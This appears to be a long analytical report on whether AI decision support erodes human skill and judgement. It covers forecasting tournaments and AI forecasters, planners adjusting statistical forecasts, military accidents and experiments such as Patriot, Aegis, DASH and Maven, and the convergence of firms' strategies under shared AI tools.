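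Juniors who do less of the work learn less. In *Shadow Learning*, Matt Beane (2019) reports seeing this with surgical robots, which changed who did the work in a similar way, though they are not AI advisers. A surgeon doing a traditional open operation needs a trainee's help, so the trainee gets to practise. With a robot, the surgeon could do nearly everything alone, and trainees spent most of their time watching. A minority still became skilled, often by bending the rules to get practice elsewhere.

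But AI can also speed up training. In the call centre, agents who used the assistant and had two months of experience performed about as well as agents who had more than six months of experience and no assistant. Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), cited in the Japanese colonoscopy team's reply, found that training with AI detection improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Ehsan and colleagues are more worried about newcomers. They saw experienced clinicians ignore RadPlan in unusual cases, while less experienced staff sometimes had a false sense of security. They suspect that skills will erode most among people who never fully learned to plan by hand.

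No researchers have yet followed a group of juniors from AI-assisted work into senior positions and measured their judgement there, because the tools are too new. The evidence that some firms are hiring fewer beginners is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those firms will run short of good decision-makers. They might produce as many as before if they teach their smaller intakes better.

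Hospitals have some idea of how much practice a beginner needs. Pedersen and colleagues cite research estimating that a trainee should do 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. A hospital that adopts AI can check whether its trainees still do that many. A firm that wants to protect the training of its future strategists has no comparable target.

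## Forecasting teams and their scored records

Every prediction a forecaster makes can be scored, which gives forecasters a kind of target that a strategist's training lacks. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* He began to collect experts' predictions and check them against events. A good forecasting question has a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, so nobody can later claim to have meant something else.

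The scores measure judgement about world events more clearly than company records do. They cover only the foresight part of strategy, though.

### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

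Suppose one analyst gives a merger a 60% chance of approval and another gives it 90%.

| Forecast | Score if regulators approve | Score if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The bolder analyst's score is 0.15 better if regulators approve the merger and 0.45 worse if they refuse. Her forecast is therefore better on average only if regulators approve such mergers more than 75% of the time.

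Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts on about a million questions and contracts generally matched how often events happened, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters can also be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a third of all questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 33% every time has perfect calibration but a Brier score of 0.22, hardly better than always answering 50%.

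Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A team's score may improve from 0.20 to 0.15 because a quiet year made the questions easier, so a fair comparison needs the same questions or a correction for difficulty.

### What training and practice achieved before AI

In 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a tournament to find the best ways to get forecasts from people and combine them, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned some volunteers to training in probability and some to teams. In *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that accuracy improved with training, with working in teams, and with grouping the top 2% of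 forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, into teams together.

Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of forecasting training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. Practice also helped, separately from the training.

These gains lasted surprisingly well. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that one tutorial improved accuracy for the whole tournament year, and that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. Luck alone would have kept about 2% of them there. But the superforecasters practised constantly, worked with able colleagues and had their forecasts scored regularly. Their record shows that people can get better at foresight and stay better while they keep working at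 it. It doesn't show how long the skill would last if software did most of the forecasting.

### Two early trials of machine help

IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether volunteers could predict geopolitical events better when they saw machine forecasts, which were statistical projections of past data (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one competing system, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's predictions did better than those who saw only the historical data. The whole system, which also combined human and machine forecasts automatically, beat a group that had no machine predictions.

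*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM assistants with 991 people who made forecasts. One group used GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, which are the frequencies of similar events in the past. The control group used an older model that did not help with the forecasts directly. Both groups with GPT-4-Turbo were more accurate than the control group, by 24% to 28%. When one question with an unusually large influence on the result was excluded, the improvement was 41% with the superforecaster assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

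The experiment does not show that people benefit from talking a question through whatever the quality of the advice, because it did not isolate the reason for the gain, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. The poor assistant still had all of GPT-4-Turbo's information on the topic, which may have contributed to the gain. ChatGPT made the executives' forecasts of Nvidia's share price worse, so talking a question through with an AI doesn't always help.

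Both trials now belong to history, since the machines were much weaker than today's. They also measured only assisted performance.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI forecasters have overtaken the general public and are now about level with the best people on short-term questions. One main source of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5, the best model in that sample, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, so their typical forecasts were about 32 and 28 percentage points from the outcome. *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from November 2025, described a system that already matched superforecasters, but it used questions whose answers were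 known by the time of the test, and an online search can leak such answers.

By July 2026 the gap on live questions had probably closed too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

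Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

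Human forecasters may be copying the market price too. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants reliably beat the market price they had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season and can discuss them with one another, while the AI systems, or bots, cannot see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

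100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero is a tie. The last column below translates each average into a probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 50% to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
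| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50% |

The summer result is effectively a tie (p = 0.935), although that p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. As individuals, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus competition open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but cautions that these results are closer to those of an exhibition than a strict contest.

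A planning team needs to know whether sales will rise, but also needs answers to harder, conditional questions, such as what would happen if it opened a depot. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

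Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, for the same reason as DoorDash's coupon figures. Sales may be higher in towns with new depots only because chains choose towns that are already growing. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what the rejected option would have led to, which no company can do.

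### Whether people still add anything

A person can be a worse forecaster than an AI system and still improve its forecasts, if the two make different mistakes. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested the reverse case, using four LLMs that were weaker than existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best LLM's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the LLM and existing forecasts still improved on the existing ones by 3.35% across 4,974 questions. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

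With one LLM, the basic method is

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the LLM's, and λ (lambda) is the share of the disagreement to accept, estimated from past questions. Suppose a market gives an interest-rate cut a 70% chance and the LLMs give it 55%. In the markets and crowds with the fewest participants, λ averaged 0.20, so the combined forecast would be 67%. In those with the most, it averaged 0.03, and the forecast would barely move. The newcomer had less to add where many people had already pooled what they knew.

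The formula also applies when a person's forecast is added to an AI's. It may explain why mixing the best investor's ranking with Gemini's in the crowdfunding tournament was less accurate than using Gemini's alone: the investor's ranking may have deserved some weight, but less than it got. Combining forecasts can improve accuracy less when people and machines make the same mistakes, and Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that human and AI forecasting errors tend to be correlated. Asking an LLM to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

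A forecast easily loses its independence when the forecaster sees another one first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the LLMs the existing forecast beforehand, the value of combining the two roughly halved. A planner who reads the AI's forecast before forming her own view may likewise have less to add to it.

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, tested real collaboration in a pilot where 77 people worked in teams of three on questions from a prediction market. Of these, 42 had an LLM. On a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25, people alone scored 14.7 and the LLMs alone averaged 5.5. People with LLMs averaged about 13.6, weighted by group size, so most of the LLMs' advantage was lost when people used them.

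Scores varied widely around that average. Nine people who reasoned back and forth with the LLM scored 3.8. Another nine, who used it to check guesses they had already made, scored 31.7, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The market scored 3.5, slightly better than the best group, although Ming says that group matched or beat it. She grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, so the pilot does not show that teaching people to reason back and forth with an LLM would give them the best group's results.

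Crowds of people and LLMs look more promising than human-AI pairs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups beat groups of only people or only LLMs, because people were individually less accurate but more varied. The AI systems also need to differ from one another. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading LLMs make highly correlated forecasts, so adding a forecast from a similar model helps little.

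It is an open question whether people still improve the best AI forecasts. No published trial seems to have compared top forecasters using the strongest systems of late 2026 with those systems alone. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says it has not found LLMs to be as good as people at that work, though its sample is small.

People may contribute by designing and checking forecasting systems instead of making predictions themselves. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes this shift among competitors who build forecasting bots. An organisation could learn a great deal this way even if its members' own forecasts got no better, because a well-tested bot preserves lessons after its builder leaves.

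### Planners who adjust the software's numbers

Companies combined software with human judgement long before LLMs. In many supply chains, a statistical program forecasts each product's sales and a planner then adjusts the figure. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

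Large adjustments to the program's forecasts tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism. If the program predicts sales of 1,000 crates of apples, a planner who cuts the forecast to 600 probably has information the program lacks, such as news that a big customer has cancelled. A planner who raises it slightly, to 1,030, may be acting only on a hunch.

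Feedback seems to help experts who adjust a statistical program's forecasts. Legerstee and Franses (2014), in *Do Experts' SKU Forecasts Improve after Feedback?*, followed 21 experts who forecast sales of individual pharmaceutical products. The experts received feedback on their past adjustments and training in how the program worked. Over the next three months, their forecasts stayed closer to the program's and became substantially more accurate. There was no comparison group, so those months may simply have been easier to predict. The experts may also have learned mainly to leave the program's forecasts alone, which would improve their assisted performance but gives little reason to think they would have forecast better without the program.

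More accurate forecasts do not always bring better business results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions a study in which AI support improved forecasts and reduced waste but also lowered total sales. It also cites evidence that AI does best where data arrive frequently, while people remain essential for interpreting rare or unexpected situations. Strategic decisions are mostly rare ones, and boards get far less practice and slower feedback than planners or the salespeople who set prices.

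### What happens to a team after it adopts AI

No published study appears to have followed the unaided accuracy of a forecasting team's members after the team adopted AI, or the correlation between their errors. The second measure matters because a team's combined forecast relies on its members' mistakes cancelling out. If n members are equally accurate and their errors average zero, then

team's Brier score = V × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

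where V is each member's own score and r is the correlation between their errors. Take ten members who each score 0.20, with r at 0.2. Their average forecast scores 0.056. Suppose AI improves each member's score to 0.12 but raises r to 0.5. The team now scores 0.066, which is worse, although every member has improved a great deal.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closest to testing for this. Three LLMs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.77 on 568 Metaculus questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. Some of that correlation arises because all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when something surprising happens. The figures for people also come from different questions, so the true difference may be smaller.

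Spiro then looked at whether Metaculus's human crowd had moved towards the LLMs' answers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open at the time, the crowd moved that way, but no more than its general movement towards the truth would explain. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second reading was from February 2023, when few forecasters can have made a habit of using AI. It also tracked the crowd's median, which could stay the same even if individual forecasters lost skill or started to agree more.

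The recent scores of Metaculus's professional forecasters do not reliably measure unaided performance either. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

The smallest useful study would need about 130 experienced forecasters. They would first answer 50 questions without AI to set a starting score. Researchers would then randomly give half of them an AI system for six months, while the rest kept forecasting without one. At the end, everyone would answer the same 50 new questions under supervision and without AI, then another 50 with it. If scores had a standard deviation of about 0.04 after adjusting for starting scores, 65 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.02, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

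The answers given without AI would show whether the AI users had lost skill and whether their errors had become more alike than the other group's. Both groups would answer the same questions, so surprising events would affect them equally. Using questions that resolve within a few weeks would keep the study under a year. The hardest part would probably be finding 65 good forecasters willing to go without AI for six months.

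## Military exercises, experiments and accident inquiries

Armed forces can order people to work without AI, so they could run a trial that good forecasters might refuse to join if it were voluntary. They also rehearse decisions in exercises and hold formal inquiries after accidents, whereas few companies hold one after a failed merger. But most of the public evidence is about decisions well below the level of strategy.

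| Level | Typical question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical warning | Is the object on the radar an enemy missile? | Patriot and Aegis accidents, aircraft-recognition experiments |
| Targeting | What should we strike, and with which weapon? | The DASH 2 experiment, the Maven system, the Minab strike |
| Operational planning | How should aircraft, refuelling and supplies fit together in the coming battle? | The DASH 3 experiment |
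| Strategy | Should we escalate, negotiate or hold back? | A war game about a US-China crisis |

### From alert to launch

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise each launch, so the system is a form of decision support. In automatic mode it fires unless somebody intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

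One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened:

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power, and its crew did not know.
2. The Patriot computer's criteria for missiles that home in on radar were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado's flight path met them, and a symbol on the screen showed a missile heading for the battery.
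3. The Patriot crew checked for a transponder signal and got none. They lacked the codes for a second signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about what else was in the air.
4. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The crew had hardly any evidence that the computer was wrong, so this was not a clear case of automation bias. The bigger failure was the Army's, because it had left the crew without the means to check.

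The other jet was a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado contributed to this accident. Commanders had put launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing before someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

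The units had learned quickly from the Tornado accident, but their new routine was safe only as long as everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

Real attacks were also very rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots had to engage. US Patriots made 11 engagements, according to *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an earlier article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal. Two of the 11 hit friendly jets. That is one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 or so friendly flights, but nearly one in five of all engagements. A crew who knew only the first figure would trust the system far too much.

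### What the Army changed afterwards

| Part of the system | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | A new setting, Weapon Safe, made crews consent explicitly to each engagement | Automatic operation remained available |
| Authority | The Air Force had to approve every launch, even in self-defence | This restriction was still in place in 2017 |
| Training | Lessons covered incidents like those of 2003 and how to question the computer's classification | Courses were not much longer |
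| Staffing | Little | Operators still moved on before they became truly proficient |

The Army put most of its lessons into tools and routines, which could stay in place when crews changed. This is learning, but rules written after an accident mainly prevent a repeat of that accident. Crews need expertise to handle one that nobody foresaw. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

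The new rule about authority also made Patriot effectively unusable, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to get approval from the Air Force. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Hawley's team and the Army's Air Defense School tested a better training course, built on deliberate practice, with soldiers from a Patriot unit, and the results were good. Units could then buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a later desktop trainer that gives less experienced crews practice at complex decisions, so work on the problem continued.

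Much of this account comes from Hawley, who had warned against the automatic mode in 1992 and so has some reason to stress what the Army failed to do. The Defense Science Board agrees with his main point, that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and should give them more control. It also found that the transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

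### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships and can also fire automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy involved several qualified sailors in identifying each radar track and warned them in training that the equipment might fail.

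A worse accident still happened in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were under extreme stress because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

The Army's accidents involved too much trust in a machine and the Navy's involved too little. A handful of accidents in different wars is far too few to show which approach is safer. The contrast between the services may also be smaller than it looks. A 1991 Navy training manual instructed crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not give the right transponder response. A crew following that instruction might have shot down the Tornado too.

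Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot accident, the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Hawley considers accidents of this kind inevitable in complex systems, but Ding's example suggests that at least some are avoidable if developers find out how crews use the software. Companies could apply that lesson to their own AI systems at little cost.

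### Knowledge of AI and deference to it

Accidents are too few to show what kinds of people defer to machines, so researchers have turned to experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use features such as wing shape to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants saw advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied the source, how much testing and training it had supposedly had, and whether the advice was right.

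People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25% among people who knew somewhat more and 16% among those who knew the most. Deference might therefore rise soon after an organisation adopts AI and fall as its staff learn more, although Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as their knowledge grew. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

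The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had about an 8% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18% for the others. Cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

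The cadets' training in AI may explain this, but so may other differences. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. The statistical analysis adjusts for this, but it cannot remove every difference between people who choose a military academy and people who don't. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

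A second finding from the cadet experiment is doubtful. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they treat this as distrust of algorithms. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But they report 516 trials for cadets, close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If they did, the 45% includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

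### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments that came closer to operational planning, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built AI tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the tools with its own staff.

DASH 2 dealt mainly with matching weapons to targets. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says that two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude gives a less favourable account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He says the AI wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked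 because of subtle errors, such as using a sensor unsuited to the weather. Both accounts could be true if many of the staff's plans were also flawed.

More options are useful only if somebody can tell the valid ones from the flawed ones. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, the rate for one of the tools before a suggested correction, 90 of the 300 are flawed. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300, and would lose all the time the AI had saved.

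DASH 3 tested fuller plans, which covered matters such as routes, fuel and timing.

| | Time | Plans that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best AI tools | Under a minute | 97% |

These figures come from the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), which does not say who judged the plans or how many there were. The account also compares the best of the AI results with those of typical staff. The simulation did not fully include weather, and people added its effects by hand, so DASH 3 was a weak test of the kind of error Claude had described. The Air Force observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software made subtle errors.

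Lenient judging probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 97% against 48%. Good AI tools quite plausibly now write more workable battle plans than hurried staff do. But a workable plan can still be a bad idea. For example, a plan to bomb a bridge may have enough fuel, suitable weapons and perfect timing, even though the commander will need the bridge next week.

Staff came to trust the tools more as DASH 3 went on. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first, but later described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. That is a reasonable way to use them, as long as she and her colleagues can still work out the rest themselves. The Air Force did not report whether staff had become better at spotting a bad plan.

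The programme continued in 2026 with a related experiment, MASH (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*), and another round of DASH in September (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) presents the work as evidence that AI can make battle management faster and more accurate, which is a claim about performance with AI assistance. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. After 2003 the Army changed permissions quickly and training slowly, and the Air Force could easily repeat that pattern.

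### A crisis with LLMs as players

War games about international crises come closest to strategy, because players decide whether to escalate. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), researchers at Stanford University had 214 national-security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then had LLMs simulate the teams' decisions and compared the simulated decisions with the real ones.

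The LLMs were poor at simulating different kinds of people. Their decisions did not differ significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The models also differed from one another, so a staff that switched suppliers might get a different simulated opponent without realising it.

Models have improved much since then, and newer ones may play a role more convincingly. If they don't, a staff that rehearses against an LLM will practise against only one style of opponent, much as chess players who trained with early computers got little practice at punishing careless mistakes. The experiment did not test whether experts make better decisions when an LLM advises them, so it provides little evidence about decision support at the level of strategy.

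### Maven in exercises and in the war on Iran

The US armed forces have repeatedly used an AI system called the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, in exercises and in war. It combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven before 2026. In that research, the corps performed about as well with 20 people as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

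This gain in efficiency also makes the organisation dependent on Maven. If Maven fails, 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000, so the organisation performs worse without AI than it did before, even if no individual has lost any skill. A company that cuts its planning staff after buying AI would be in the same position.

The United States used Maven extensively in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Staff may have examined many of those targets before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking them.

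One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's LLM Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

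The three suggested causes would call for different remedies. If the records wrongly listed the school as a military site, the remedy is better data, because a careful officer with no AI could have made the same mistake. If staff followed the software despite warnings, that was automation bias. If commanders set a pace that left no time for checking, their procedures were at fault, and training officers to be more sceptical would not have helped much. More than one of these could be true, and nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much each contributed.

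### Secrecy, rare wars and staff rotation

Other armed forces, and companies with similar problems, may learn little even from a finished inquiry, because they see only what the government chooses to release. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot report and kept the rest classified. It also admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the accidents.

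Wars are also too rare to give much practice, and success in one can mislead people about the next. The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very confident in Patriot, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced both the crews' experience and their training. This resembles the "confidence trap" that Zollo found among banks that made many acquisitions. A good record can also make individuals less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The recruiters similarly made less effort when they had better AI.

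When people rotate to new posts, their unit loses whatever skill they had gained. Armed Forces Journal cites research suggesting that a Patriot operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent. If it takes three years and the Army moves people on after two, a unit will never have a competent operator, however long it owns the system. Newcomers were also unlikely to bring the fresh beliefs that made turnover useful in March's simulation, because they had all learned the same drills.

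None of these experiments and inquiries tested whether staff officers still plan well without AI after using it for a year or two. The Air Force is well placed to find out because it already has a score from DASH 3 for staff working alone. Every year, it could set similar problems, without AI, for officers who use the tools daily and officers who don't have them yet. If the regular users fell well below 48% and the others did not, that would be strong evidence of deskilling.

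## Whether organisations that use the same AI become alike

A firm can keep all its planners' skills and still end up worse off after adopting AI if its rivals start making the same choices. The hypothetical grocery chain's plan came to resemble its main rival's after both bought the same tool, but that overlap was an assumption. Researchers have looked for real overlap in the models' advice, in the work people produce with AI, and in the prices, accounts and share holdings of competing firms.

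### Words, ideas, decisions and errors

Four things can become more alike, and any of them can change without the others.

| What becomes alike | How researchers measure it | Example with two grocery chains |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Shared words and phrases | Both plans promise "seamless convenience" |
| Ideas | Scores for similarity of meaning, or a count of distinct ideas | Both plans consider home delivery in rural areas |
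| Decisions | Prices, spending, holdings or products | Both chains build a depot in the same town |
| Errors | Correlation between mistakes on questions with known answers | Both chains overestimate demand in that town |

Two chains could both promise "seamless convenience" when one means home delivery and the other means small shops near stations. They could also choose the same depot in documents that share almost no phrases.

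Company filings are a poor guide to strategy because their wording can change when strategy doesn't. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Dyer and colleagues, which found that US annual reports were growing longer and more redundant years before ChatGPT. *More Than Human*, which covers 2015 to 2024, finds that AI-generated language has since become more common in earnings calls. If those calls start to sound alike, the reason may just be that firms are drafting them with the same software.

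To compare ideas across many texts, researchers usually have a program convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' lists of numbers. Two texts score 1 if their lists point the same way and about 0 if they have nothing in common. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

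The embedding score is only a rough measure of whether two answers share the same ideas, because any two answers to the same question share a topic. Two memos, one recommending a depot and the other opposing it, could score as quite similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with the embedding score and at 0.61 with a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

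### The same advice for every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked LLMs to choose a side in seven common business tensions, such as whether to make a distinctive product or sell a standard one, and whether to use technology to support workers or replace them. The models mostly favoured distinctive products, supporting workers and long-term plans, whatever the company's circumstances. The researchers call this leaning towards fashionable answers "trendslop".

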